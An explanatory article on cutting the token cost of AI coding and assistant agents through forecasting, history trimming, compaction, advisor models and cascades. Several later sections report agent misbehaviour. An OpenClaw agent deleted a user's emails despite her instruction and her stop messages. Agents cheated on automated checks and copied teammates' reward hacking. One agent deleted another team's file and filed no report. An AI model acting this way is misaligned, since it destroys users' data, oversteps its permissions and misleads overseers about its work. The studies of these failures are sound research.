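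The estimates correlated only weakly with actual token use. The highest correlation was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. That accounts for only about 15% of the variation in use. For input tokens, which affect the bill more, the highest correlation was 0.38, for Kimi-K2.

Every model also tended to underestimate its token use, especially for input. The underestimates became worse when Bai and colleagues removed the worked example, so the example did not cause them. A plausible reason for the low estimates is that input grows faster than the number of calls, so an agent that needs twice as many calls as it expected will use more than twice the input it expected.

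Producing an estimate also costs money. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the estimate as on the task. Sonnet 4.5 used about a third as many tokens as the task took, and GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many. Estimates this rough may help identify the tasks most likely to be expensive, but they are too inaccurate to use as price quotes.

### Forecasting while the agent works

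*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) makes a forecast before the run and revises it after every call. The system is a set of small statistical models trained on records of finished runs. Their inputs include the size of the last call, the items left on the agent's to-do list and the number of calls since the agent last made progress. Because the system doesn't use a language model to make the estimate, its forecasts for a run on SWE-bench Verified take about 33 milliseconds in total.

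TokenCast describes any stretch of a run with three numbers: the number of calls n, the growth in the history g, and a remainder b. The remainder is whatever the stretch uses beyond the cost of sending its opening history n times. If a stretch starts with a history of L tokens, its total consumption is:

consumption = nL + b

When stretch B follows stretch A, each call in B also has to take in the text that A added. The remainder for the two together is therefore:

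b = b(A) + b(B) + n(B) × g(A)

For example, if A adds 15,000 tokens to the history and B takes 20 calls, the last term adds 300,000 tokens. As soon as the agent has opened a large file, a forecast based on this formula can include the tokens the file will add to later calls.

In one run, a model answered a question about a very long document on its first call, but failed to save the answer because the file already existed. It needed five more calls to inspect the file, replace it and check the result. Each of the six calls included the initial history of 129,714 tokens, which accounted for 778,284 of the run's 787,465 tokens. After the failed save, TokenCast raised its forecast from 526,000 tokens to 835,000.

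Ouyang and colleagues collected 11,712 runs on 240 tasks, using six models and two agent programs. They compared TokenCast's predictions of token use with those of four other methods, including an agent's own estimate. Before a run began, TokenCast was on average 2.2% less accurate than the best alternative in each comparison. Once it could use information from finished calls, its error in predicting the remaining tokens was 27.8% smaller on average.

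Even then, the forecasts are far from exact. For GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, forecasts made before the start were off by an average of 144,000 tokens, or 30% of average consumption. Forecasts made during the run were off by an average of 80,000, or 28% of the average amount still to come. TokenCast also needs records of similar work. On an unfamiliar type of task, its errors during the run were 47% larger than those in the agent's own estimates. After training on 20 tasks of that type, its errors were 15% smaller than the agent's.

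### Caps, early stops and approval

The simplest use of a token count is to end a run when it reaches a limit. Ouyang and colleagues set that limit at 30 million tokens while collecting their data, along with limits of 500 calls and two hours. The token limit is about 63 times what GPT-5.4 used on an average SWE-bench Verified task, so it would only stop a run that had gone badly out of control.

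A tighter cap cuts off more runs, and the tokens they used before the cutoff must still be paid for. With a forecast, the program can stop a run as soon as the tokens already used plus those still expected exceed the budget. Ouyang and colleagues tested this by replaying 288 recorded GPT-5.4 runs under seven budgets. They tuned TokenCast on separate runs so that it would let as many runs finish as a plain cap did. The table shows four of the budgets, with the last two columns calculated from their results.

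| Budget (tokens) | Runs that finished | Tokens per run, plain cap | Tokens per run, with forecasts | Tokens per finished run, plain cap | Tokens per finished run, with forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 174,000 | 30.2% | 154,700 | 101,100 | 512,000 | 335,000 |
| 234,000 | 50.0% | 190,700 | 141,200 | 381,000 | 282,000 |
| 357,000 | 69.8% | 237,400 | 197,200 | 340,000 | 283,000 |
| 604,000 | 89.9% | 280,700 | 258,800 | 312,000 | 288,000 |

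Forecasts saved 34.6% of the tokens at the tightest budget, 7.8% at the loosest and 21.3% on average across all seven budgets. With a plain cap, the lowest budget per run uses the most tokens per finished run, because most of the tokens go to runs that the cap cuts off. Forecasts remove much of that waste. Asking GPT-5.4 for its own updated estimates did worse than using no forecast, because the estimates alone took an average of 166,000 tokens per run.

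In this test, a run counts as finished if it reached its recorded end, whether or not it fixed the bug. GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort produced a correct fix in only about two fifths of its attempts. The replay therefore can't show whether early stopping lowers the cost per success. The saving per success might be larger than the table suggests if the stopped runs were mostly failures, or smaller if they included difficult bugs that the agent would eventually have fixed.

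Bai and colleagues suggest that a provider could also use a forecast to warn the user about a run that looks expensive, ask for approval or offer another way of doing the task. Forecasts are weakest before the run starts, so asking during the run gives the user better information. However, the cache may expire if the user is slow to reply.

When a program can check the result automatically, limiting spending may not require a forecast. Sun and colleagues started each task at the lowest effort setting and moved to the highest only if the result failed a check. This solved at least as many tasks as using the highest setting from the start for every model and benchmark they tried. It also cost less for most of the proprietary models.

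## Removing old material from an agent's history

A developer can save tokens without stopping a run early by deleting parts of its history, which shortens the input to each later call. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (Xiao, Gao and colleagues, 2026), first released in September 2025, looked for material to delete in 100 runs of Trae Agent, an open-source coding agent. On an average bug from SWE-bench Verified, the history grew to 48,400 tokens over 40 steps, including 30,400 tokens of tool results.

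Almost every run contained three kinds of waste. Useless information never mattered to the task, such as a list of cache files or pages of routine build messages. Redundant information repeats something already in the history. For example, to edit a file, the agent writes out old lines it has already read along with their replacements, and the tool then sends the replacements back. Expired information was useful earlier but no longer is. An agent looking for a bug may open several files, but once it finds the faulty one, it rarely needs the others.

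### A cheaper model that trims the history

Xiao and colleagues first gave the agent a tool for erasing its own old steps. Even strong models often didn't use it and kept fixing the bug, even when prompted to do nothing but erase. The researchers therefore gave the job to a separate model, GPT-5 mini, which cost about a twelfth as much as the agent's model, Claude 4 Sonnet. They called the system AgentDiet.

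AgentDiet works two steps behind the agent. After step 10, for example, GPT-5 mini receives steps 7 to 10 and shortens step 8. The system skips steps of 500 tokens or fewer and discards any edit that saves 500 or fewer. In one run, it cut a test report from 1,995 tokens to 259 by replacing the list of passed tests with a short note and keeping the one failed test.

The researchers tested AgentDiet on 200 bugs from SWE-bench Verified and on Multi-SWE-bench Flash, which has 300 harder problems in seven other programming languages. The costs below include the fees for using GPT-5 mini.

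| Agent's model and benchmark | Cut in input tokens | Cost per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | 39.9% | $0.535 → $0.422 | 64.5% → 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, SWE-bench Verified | 40.9% | $0.385 → $0.285 | 50.5% → 52.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, Multi-SWE-bench Flash | 40.4% | $1.277 → $0.933 | 40.0% → 39.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Multi-SWE-bench Flash | 59.7% | $0.701 → $0.449 | 21.7% → 22.7% |

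Trimming the history cut costs by 21% to 36% and barely changed success rates. The saving was largest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, partly because the model tended to repeat invalid tool calls when its history got long, and trimming reduced the number of runs that hit the 100-step limit from 66 to 26.

### When an edit pays for itself

Deleting D tokens saves their cache-read price on every later call. Against that, the developer pays R for the call to the trimming model. The edit also breaks the cache, so the program has to write the T tokens from the edited point onward to the cache again instead of reading them. The number of later calls needed to break even is:

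calls = (R + T × (write price − read price)) ÷ (D × read price)

The table applies this to Claude Fable 5.2, with GPT-6 Luna doing the trimming in the first two rows. The other recent steps are assumed to be 1,000 tokens each. The last column shows the result if cache reads cost a tenth of the input price, as they did on Anthropic's models when Xiao and colleagues ran their tests.

| Edit | Tokens removed | Tokens cached again | Calls to break even | With reads at a tenth of input price |
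|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000-token test report, two steps back | 1,740 | 1,260 | 38 | 9 |
| 20,000-token log, two steps back | 19,500 | 1,500 | 5 | 2 |
| 5,000-token file with 50,000 tokens after it | 5,000 | 50,000 | 490 | 115 |

In a 40-step run, an edit that breaks even after nine calls is usually worthwhile, but one that needs 38 calls pays off only if it is made almost at the start. When cache reads are cheaper, each deletion saves less, but rebuilding the cache costs about the same. At current prices, the best candidates for deletion are very large outputs that the agent has just finished using.

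Trimming a tool result before it first enters the cache would be cheaper still, but then the agent never sees the original. When Xiao and colleagues tried this on 100 bugs, the agent fixed 59 instead of 65.

Trimming can also change what the agent does next. In *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues (2026) deleted material at random from the histories of two agents working on the same 100 bugs. When they left the two latest steps intact, 37 of 42 tests showed no significant drop in the number of bugs solved. With cache reads at a tenth of the input price, the deletions didn't lower the bill in any of the 42 tests, though they would have in 26 if all input tokens had cost the same.

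Part of the extra cost came from agents fetching deleted material again. In most tests, they fetched a deleted file again significantly more often than one still in the history, up to five times as often.

Random deletion is probably only part of the reason these results look so much worse than AgentDiet's. Xiao and colleagues also deleted 75% of the tokens in long steps at random, and their agent's costs still fell by about a fifth. They left short steps alone, so they invalidated the cache less often. The two studies also used different models and step limits.

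Removing tokens does not always lower the actual bill. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) compared 2,848 paired runs of coding agents. Cost rose 6.8% when an estimated 38% of the raw tool output was removed, because the agents did more diagnosis, testing and rereading.

### Masking old tool results

Masking replaces old tool results with a short placeholder and keeps the agent's reasoning and commands, and it needs no second model. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) compared masking with summarizing on all 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The masked agent could see the results of its last ten steps. With the model Qwen3-Coder 480B, masking cut the cost per bug from $1.29 to $0.61, and summarizing cut it to $0.64. The agent solved between 53% and 55% of the bugs whether it used masking, summarizing or neither.

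The results were less favorable for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning turned on. Masking and summaries each cut its cost by more than half, but its success rate fell from 40.4% to 36.4% with masking and 31.4% with summaries. The right number of visible steps also depends on the agent program. Keeping ten steps visible worked badly in OpenHands, which needed a much larger window.

This kind of masking would be a poor choice on Fable 5.2. The window moves forward on every call, so the program has to cache the last ten steps again each time. In the 100-call session priced earlier, if 800 of the 1,000 tokens added per call are tool results, masking would raise the total from $3.36 to more than $10.

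Masking old tool results in one batch works better. If the program masks the first 40 results after call 50, caching the later text again costs about 17 cents, but the shorter history saves 32 cents over the remaining 50 calls. The net saving is 15 cents, or about 5% of the bill. With cache reads at a tenth of the input price, the same edit would have saved $1.12 out of $7.45. Neither figure includes the cost of the agent reopening a file whose contents were masked.

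### Summaries, fresh sessions and subagents

Compaction replaces most or all of the history with a summary. Many agent programs do this automatically when the context window is nearly full. Compaction avoids much of the caching problem because little or no old text remains after the edit.

Suppose a Fable 5.2 agent has 20,000 tokens of opening text and 100,000 of later history, and it turns the history into a 2,000-token summary. Reading the history from the cache costs 2.4 cents, writing the summary 8 cents and caching it 2 cents. Each later call saves about 2 cents, so the summary pays for itself after seven calls. If the agent has to reopen four files of 5,000 tokens each, the summary takes about 21 calls to pay for itself.

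The agent may also need more steps. Lindenbauer and colleagues found that summaries lengthened Qwen3-Coder's runs by 15%, perhaps because a summary hides signs that the agent is stuck. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026), compaction used 12% to 46% fewer tokens than the full history in three of four settings. In the fourth, it used 6.9% more because it added nearly six steps per task.

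Using a cheaper model to write the summary can make the agent perform worse. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write summaries for agents reproducing research papers. Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well with these summaries as with its own, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43.

Starting a new session removes the history without a model call to summarize it. Splitting the 200-call session priced earlier into two sessions of 100 calls would save $1.81 on Fable 5.2. Reading a 5,000-token file at the start of the second session costs about 15 cents, including its cost in later calls, so twelve such files would use up the saving. A new session therefore makes the most sense when the next task needs little from the last one.

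A subagent is a separate agent that does part of the work in its own context and returns only the result. exe.dev uses a similar approach in Shelley, whose search tool calls a language model. Suppose an agent with 100,000 tokens of history needs 20 calls to search a code base, and each call adds 2,000 tokens. On Fable 5.2, the search would cost about 88 cents, excluding output, and carrying the results through 50 more calls would cost another 40 cents. A subagent that starts with 10,000 tokens and returns a short answer could do the same search for about 62 cents in total. The subagent saves less if it has to reread files that the main agent has already seen. Salle and colleagues leave a direct comparison of subagents and compaction to future work.

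### Keeping a small internal state

A summary still takes tokens to write and read. *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the text history with a small set of numbers that the system updates after every action. One part of the set stores what the agent has learned. The other parts store competing guesses about what it hasn't seen, such as which drawer contains an object. The model receives the whole set as the equivalent of 12 tokens, however long the task has lasted.

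On 200 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, LAMB used 4,015 input tokens per task. The same 8-billion-weight model, Qwen3-8B, used 297,154 with its full history and no special training. Output fell from 657 tokens to 211, and time per task fell from 60 seconds to 19.

Much of that gap comes from LAMB's training, which let it finish in about 14 steps instead of 41. Input per step fell by a factor of about 25, and total input by a factor of 74. PABU, a trained system that keeps its notes as text, used 5,037 input tokens, so LAMB's advantage over a good text-based method was about 20%. LAMB completed 92.5% of the tasks within 30 actions, and PABU completed 86.5%. Gemini 3 Flash, with the full history and no special training, completed 97.5%.

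LAMB also needs access to the model's internals, so a developer who uses Claude or GPT through an API can't add it. It needs training data from a simulator as well, and household games are much simpler than a large software project.

### The instruction that disappeared

All these methods risk losing something the agent needs. The agent can reopen a file that is no longer in its history, but if a summary leaves out a limit that the user set in conversation, there may be no other copy.

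This reportedly happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to suggest emails to archive or delete, and told it "don't action until I tell you to." In a post quoted on Willison's blog, she said this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails before she physically intervened.

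Compaction is Yue's own explanation, and it accounts for only part of what happened. It doesn't explain why the agent kept going after she sent three messages telling it to stop. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that she had already deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but didn't know whether she had missed one.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with a smaller model, gpt-oss-120b. Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing without permission in 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted something without permission in 30 of the 100, and in 28 of those 30 the instruction was missing from the summary. Across a wider set of tests, mostly on small models, the summarizing methods kept an average of only 17% of such limits.

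Stronger models keep more rules when they summarize, but they still lose some. Salle and colleagues gave agents a programming task with three rules against cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73, although the summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. The losses grew as agents summarized earlier summaries. The missing rules don't explain the cheating in these runs, because it began before the first summary.

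In 44 real coding sessions, the next summary lost 6% of the users' requests for features, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out from its files what it was building, but the files rarely record what it mustn't touch. A benchmark that scores only the finished program would miss most of this loss.

The simplest protection is to keep standing instructions outside the text that the model summarizes. Salle and colleagues used an agent program that restores the system prompt unchanged after each compaction, so standing instructions placed there survive. But users often set limits mid-conversation. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any limits into a separate list and attach the list to every summary. This preserved more than 90% of the limits. On Fable 5.2, reading a 500-token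 list from the cache costs a hundredth of a cent per call.

An agent may still break an instruction that remains in its context. When Wang and colleagues repeated the user's limit right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails without permission in 13 of 100 sessions. For actions that are hard to undo, such as deletion, it is safer for the program itself to block the tool until the user confirms, because that check doesn't depend on what remains in the model's context.

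## Using the strongest model at only some steps

Shortening the history makes each call cheaper. An agent can also call an expensive model less often, by taking several actions after each call or leaving some work to a cheaper model.

### Several moves from one response

In *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 20 text games whose rules the agents had to discover by playing. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to a promotion and working hard doesn't, so a model can't rely on what it learned in training. Each agent played each game five times in a row, or ten times for the five hardest. Li and colleagues repeated each series three times and averaged the agent's best results, on a scale where 100 is roughly the best possible score. The best human players averaged 84.3.

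The table compares six ways of running the same model, Kimi K3. Costs are estimates based on token counts and list prices.

| Agent program | What it carries over between games | Score | Calls per game | Input tokens | Generated tokens | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | Its session so far | 68.5 | 8.1 | 550,000 | 7,200 | $0.313 |
| Memory | Full record of earlier games | 63.3 | 27.0 | 1,260,000 | 6,700 | $0.586 |
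| EvoTest | A rewritten prompt and a program that tracks the game | 62.4 | 24.1 | 140,000 | 24,600 | $0.658 |
| Reflexion | Lessons written after each game | 61.6 | 29.2 | 380,000 | 9,100 | $0.300 |
| ReasoningBank | A collection of short lessons | 59.9 | 29.8 | 340,000 | 12,300 | $0.340 |
| AWM | Sequences of moves that worked | 56.1 | 28.4 | 260,000 | 7,300 | $0.224 |

OpenCode is a general coding agent, so the model can write a command that plays several moves. In one game it played nine moves after a single call and sent only the last 60 lines of output back to the model. The other five programs call the model for every move. OpenCode's average call took in about 68,000 tokens, compared with 47,000 for Memory, but OpenCode made so few calls that its total input was less than half of Memory's. It could also run calculations and check plans before moving, so playing several moves at once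 is probably not the only reason it scored higher.

On Claude Fable 5.2, with 100,000 tokens of history in the cache, making one call for nine moves instead of one call per move would save 16 cents in cache reads. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* applies the same idea to ordinary tools. An agent that needs one column of a large table can extract it with a short script instead of passing the whole table through the model, which would add every row to the history.

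The drawback is that the model can't react to the second move before the program makes the third. In a game this loses a few points, but with payments or deletions it is safer for the model to check each result before the next step.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Action Reparameterization for Efficient Agent Inference*, trained small models to shorten their actions by replacing predictable text, such as the fixed wording of a tool call, with single symbols. The models still wrote out search queries in full. With Qwen3-8B, the method cut action tokens by 27.1% on a question-answering benchmark but only 2.9% on a web-browsing one, and success rates rose slightly on both. Like LAMB, the method needs access to the model's internals.

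### Why Kimi K3 cost less than Claude Sonnet 5

Kimi K3 costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. *Cost Optimization on the Claude API* (Lehrburger, 2026) lists Sonnet 5's August 2026 prices as $2 and $10. Despite its higher token prices, Kimi K3 cost less per game when both models ran in OpenCode, at $0.313 compared with $1.33 for Sonnet 5. It also scored higher, 68.5 compared with 55.9.

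Caching probably explains most of why Sonnet 5's bill was more than four times Kimi K3's. Li and colleagues point out that Kimi K3 used fewer tokens, but Sonnet 5 used only about 30% more, which isn't enough to account for the difference. Excluding 11 cents for output, Kimi K3's input cost about 37 cents per million tokens, an eighth of its list price, so most of that input must have come from the cache. Sonnet 5's tokens cost an average of $1.82 per million, close to its full input price.

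Claude Opus 5 shows a similar gap between two agent programs. In Anthropic's program, Claude Code, it used 710,000 tokens per game, cost $0.65 and scored 81.8. In OpenCode it used 540,000 tokens, cost $2.57 and scored 74.5. Switching to a cheaper model may therefore save a developer less than fixing the cache.

### A cheap model with an expensive advisor

In April 2026 Anthropic released a tool that lets a cheaper model, the executor, run the loop and consult a stronger one, the advisor. Anthropic's *Advisor tool* explains how it works. When the executor calls the tool, Anthropic's servers send the advisor the whole transcript, including the instructions, tool descriptions and tool results. The advisor, which has no tools, writes a plan or a correction, and the executor continues from there. The advice is usually 400 to 700 tokens, or 1,400 to 1,800 with the advisor's reasoning, and Anthropic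 bills these tokens at the advisor's price.

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that giving Claude Sonnet 4.6 an Opus 4.6 advisor raised the share of SWE-bench Multilingual bugs it solved by 2.7 percentage points and cut the cost per task by 11.9%, compared with Sonnet alone. However, Sonnet used extended reasoning only when it worked alone, so some of the saving may have come from turning reasoning off.

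The results for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 are clearer. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research questions, its score rose from 19.7% to 41.2% with an Opus advisor, and neither run used extended reasoning. Sonnet alone still scored higher, but Haiku with the advisor cost 85% less per task and roughly a fifth to a quarter as much per correct answer.

These savings depend on how much text the advisor has to read. The 100-call session priced earlier costs $3.36 on Fable 5.2 and about 19 cents on Claude Haiku 5.5. Suppose Haiku runs the session and consults Fable twice, once with 30,000 tokens of history and once with 110,000. Fable costs $1.12 to read the two transcripts and about 13 cents to write the advice. Adding Haiku's own calls brings the total to $1.44. That is less than half the price of using Fable throughout, but the two consultations make up 87% of it.

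The advisor's output costs more than its input only when the transcript is short, although Anthropic calls output the largest cost. Output tokens usually cost five times as much as uncached input tokens, so 1,600 tokens of advice cost as much as reading 8,000 tokens of uncached history. In long sessions, consulting the advisor early, while the transcript is still short, saves more than shortening its advice.

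Caching for the advisor is off by default because it pays off only from about the third consultation. In the example, it would save about a cent over two consultations. If Haiku also consulted Fable at 70,000 tokens, caching would save 56 cents, as long as the consultations were less than five minutes apart.

### When the executor doesn't ask

The executor normally decides when to consult the advisor. Lehrburger tested this arrangement on an agent that handles car insurance claims for a fictional company. The agent looks up the claim, the policy and the customer's history, then approves the claim, denies it, or sends it to a supervisor or the fraud unit. Each setup in the table handled the same ten claims twice. The last column gives the cost per success.

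| Setup | Correct decisions out of 20 | Cost per claim | Cost per correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, low effort | 20 | 12.1 cents | 12.1 cents |
| Sonnet 5, medium effort | 20 | 5.0 cents | 5.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5, low effort | 17 | 5.0 cents | 5.9 cents |
| Sonnet 5, low effort, with Opus 5 advisor | 16 | 6.3 cents | 7.8 cents |
| Haiku 4.5 | 11 | 1.9 cents | 3.5 cents |
| Haiku 4.5 with Opus 5 advisor | 16 | 11.1 cents | 13.9 cents |

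Haiku with Opus as its advisor cost more per correct decision than Opus alone, and it got four claims wrong. Whenever an executor consulted Opus, the decision was correct. The errors came on borderline claims that the executor decided without consulting it. As Lehrburger explains, recognizing a hard case takes the judgment that the cheaper model lacks. Twenty decisions are too few to rank setups that score within a claim or two of each other, but cheaper models are likely to miss hard cases in other tasks too.

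A fixed rule can instead determine when the executor consults the advisor. Lehrburger suggests a consultation when the payout or the fraud score exceeds a threshold. For coding, Anthropic offers instructions that require the executor to consult the advisor before it first changes a file. A close variant of these instructions raised Haiku 4.5's success rate by about 7.5 percentage points on an internal coding benchmark, but lowered its accuracy by about 4 points on web research. On tasks where the executor would normally first ask for advice at its seventh call or later, a reminder to ask at its second call was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, perhaps because the advisor had so little to read.

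Lehrburger also tried dividing the work in advance. Five Haiku subagents gathered the facts, and Sonnet 5 made the decision from a condensed version of the company's manual. This setup got 18 of 20 decisions right and cost 1.9 cents per claim. Both errors were on the same claim, where the driver was the policyholder's son, who lived at home. The full manual makes an exception for this case, but the condensed version leaves it out.

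Haiku alone costs only 3.5 cents per correct decision, but the company wouldn't know which 9 of the 20 decisions were wrong. Cost per success is a fair measure only if something catches the failures. Course slides from UT Austin therefore add the cost of human review and rework to the total before dividing by the number of accepted results.

### What the cascade formula leaves out

In a cascade, a cheap model handles every case and passes some of them to a more expensive one. The idea of routing between language models goes back to *FrugalGPT* (2023) and *RouteLLM* (2024), which dealt mainly with single questions. The basic formula is:

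average cost = cheap model's cost + share passed on × strong model's cost

If the cheap model costs 5 cents per question, the strong one costs $1, and the cheap model passes 20% of the questions to the strong one, the average cost is 25 cents per question. The cascade is cheaper than using the strong model for every question as long as the cheap model passes on less than 95% of them.

The formula works well for separate questions because the strong model has to read each one from scratch anyway. The steps of an agent share a history, but one model can't use another's cache, so the strong model has to read that history uncached the first time it is called. At Fable 5.2 prices, a first reading of a 100,000-token history costs $0.80, the same as 40 cached readings. Writing the history to the cache for later calls costs $1.00.

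Suppose GPT-6 Luna handles the 100-call session except for every tenth call, which goes to Fable 5.2. The table assumes that both models count tokens the same way.

| How the session runs | Cost |
|---|---|
| Luna on every call | $0.09 |
| Fable on every tenth call, according to the formula | $0.43 |
| Fable on every tenth call, its cache intact | $1.48 |
| Fable on every call | $3.36 |
| Fable on every tenth call, no reuse of its cache | $6.08 |

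Even when its cache works, Fable has to process the whole history once, including everything Luna added. Fable's calls, a tenth of the total, therefore cost more than 40% as much as using Fable throughout. If more than five minutes pass between Fable's calls, or the program never sets up a cache for them, the mixed session costs almost twice as much as using Fable for every call.

Switching in the other direction, from Fable to Luna, is much cheaper. Writing 100,000 tokens to Luna's cache costs 1.25 cents, less than one call to Fable with the same history already cached. This favors using the strong model to plan at the start and a cheap one for the rest, as long as the agent doesn't have to switch back often.

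Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, recommends changing models when something else, such as compaction, has already broken the cache. If compaction shrinks the history from 120,000 tokens to 22,000, switching to Fable costs about 22 cents instead of $1.20.

### Taking over or starting again

The cheap model may also make mistakes before the strong one takes over. The strong model then has to find and undo them, and each extra call includes the history of the failed work.

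Suppose a cheap model gets stuck after building up 120,000 tokens of history, and Fable needs 30 more calls to finish. Having Fable take over would cost about $2.51. If Fable could do the whole task in 50 calls, starting again would cost $1.52. Taking over would be cheaper only if Fable needed about eight calls or fewer to finish. To start again, the developer must be able to undo the cheap model's changes, which is easy for code under version control but harder for emails the agent has already sent.

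A fresh start also keeps the strong model from copying the cheaper model's bad behavior. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents tasks with an automated check and a shared record of their teammates' work. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. The study tested teams of agents rather than two models taking turns in one loop, but a model that takes over a session reads a similar record.

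The cascade formula describes whole attempts better than single steps. The cheap model tries the task, a program checks the result, and the strong model starts from scratch if the check fails. With Luna at 9 cents and Fable at $3.36, sending 30% of the tasks on to Fable would cost an average of $1.10 per task. Sun and colleagues' method similarly raises the effort setting only after a failed check.

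### Cheating and cheaper models

This kind of cascade depends on the check catching the cheap model's failures. Suppose the cheap model solves 60 of 100 tasks and passes the check on 8 of the other 40 by cheating. The strong model then receives 32 tasks instead of 40, which saves about $27 at Fable's $3.36 per task, but eight wrong results count as successes. If the developer looks only at cost and pass rate, cheating makes the cheap model look better.

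The security company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

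Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, while Gemini 3.8 Flash, from the company's line of faster and cheaper models, cheated in 62.8%, according to Faisal. Replacing Neon with Flash could therefore make an agent much less trustworthy, even if it passed as many automated checks. A developer should measure cheating separately before switching.

The comparison doesn't show that cheaper models cheat more in general. The two Gemini models come from different generations, so their training may matter more than their size or price. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the same cheating rate, 4.1%, for Fable 5.2 and the cheaper Opus 5.5. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also have similar rates, at 0.8% and 1.1%. The same article puts open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, among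 the worst. Many developers choose open-weight models for their low prices.

Gray Swan's figures are also for models that run a task alone, so they don't show how often a cheap executor would cheat with a strong advisor, or whether the advisor would notice. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about major ones. That is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't measure behavior when more is at stake.

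### When the strongest model costs less

Using the strongest model throughout can be the cheapest choice if it needs fewer steps and fewer retries. Suppose another model costs half as much as Fable for every type of token but takes 100 calls to finish a task that Fable finishes in 50. An attempt then costs $1.68 with the other model and $1.52 with Fable. If Fable succeeds 90% of the time and the other model 60%, the cost per success is $1.69 for Fable and $2.80 for the other model.

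Developers can often save money by lowering the effort setting without switching models, and this doesn't break the cache if they do it at the start. Martin reports that on Cursor's benchmark, Fable 5.1 at low effort matched Fable 5 at high effort for a third of the cost. Part of the saving came from cheaper cache reads, but Fable 5.1 would still have cost about 40% less at Fable 5's prices.

A cheaper model can catch up when its mistakes are easy to fix with better instructions. In a customer support test Martin describes, Sonnet 5 at low effort handled tickets for 1 cent each, compared with 2.6 cents for Opus 5. Sonnet's accuracy was only 88.9%, but after Claude read the failed tickets and added some rules to the prompt, it rose to 98.9%, the same as Opus, at no extra cost. On 14 new tickets, Sonnet scored 90.5%.

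The argument for the strongest model is weaker against the cheapest models. A 200-call session on Luna costs about 28 cents. Even if Luna took four times as many calls as Fable and failed four times out of five, each success would cost $1.42, less than one 50-call session on Fable. But this saving depends on a check that catches every failure at almost no cost. If an engineer earning $60 an hour spent two minutes rejecting each of the four failed attempts, the review would add $8 per success.

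## A million-step puzzle solved by a cheap model that votes

A cheap model that fails four times out of five can still be good value on a short task. On a long task it may fail so often that no token price makes up for it. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, errors are independent and one wrong step ruins the result, then the chance of completing s steps is:

chance of success = p^s

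If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.99, an agent completes 10 steps 90% of the time and 100 steps 37% of the time. It completes 1,000 steps only 0.004% of the time, so a developer who starts again after each failure needs about 23,000 attempts per success. Those attempts take 23 million model calls if they all run to the end, or 2.3 million if each stops at its first error. Raising p to 0.999 cuts the number of attempts per success to 2.7.

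The number of steps depends on the kind of work as well as its length. In a pilot study for *Beyond pass@1* (2026), document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed as few as 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length needed 15 to 25. At a success rate of p = 0.99 per call, an agent would complete 8 calls without error 92% of the time and 25 calls 78% of the time.

### One move per call

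*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that completed over a million steps in a row using OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 mini. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes to the third of three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Cognizant, whose lab led the work, notes in *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) that Claude 3.7 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 had failed completely beyond about eight disks, which take 255 moves.

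MAKER uses a separate call for each move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The model returns its move and the new position, and both go into the next prompt.

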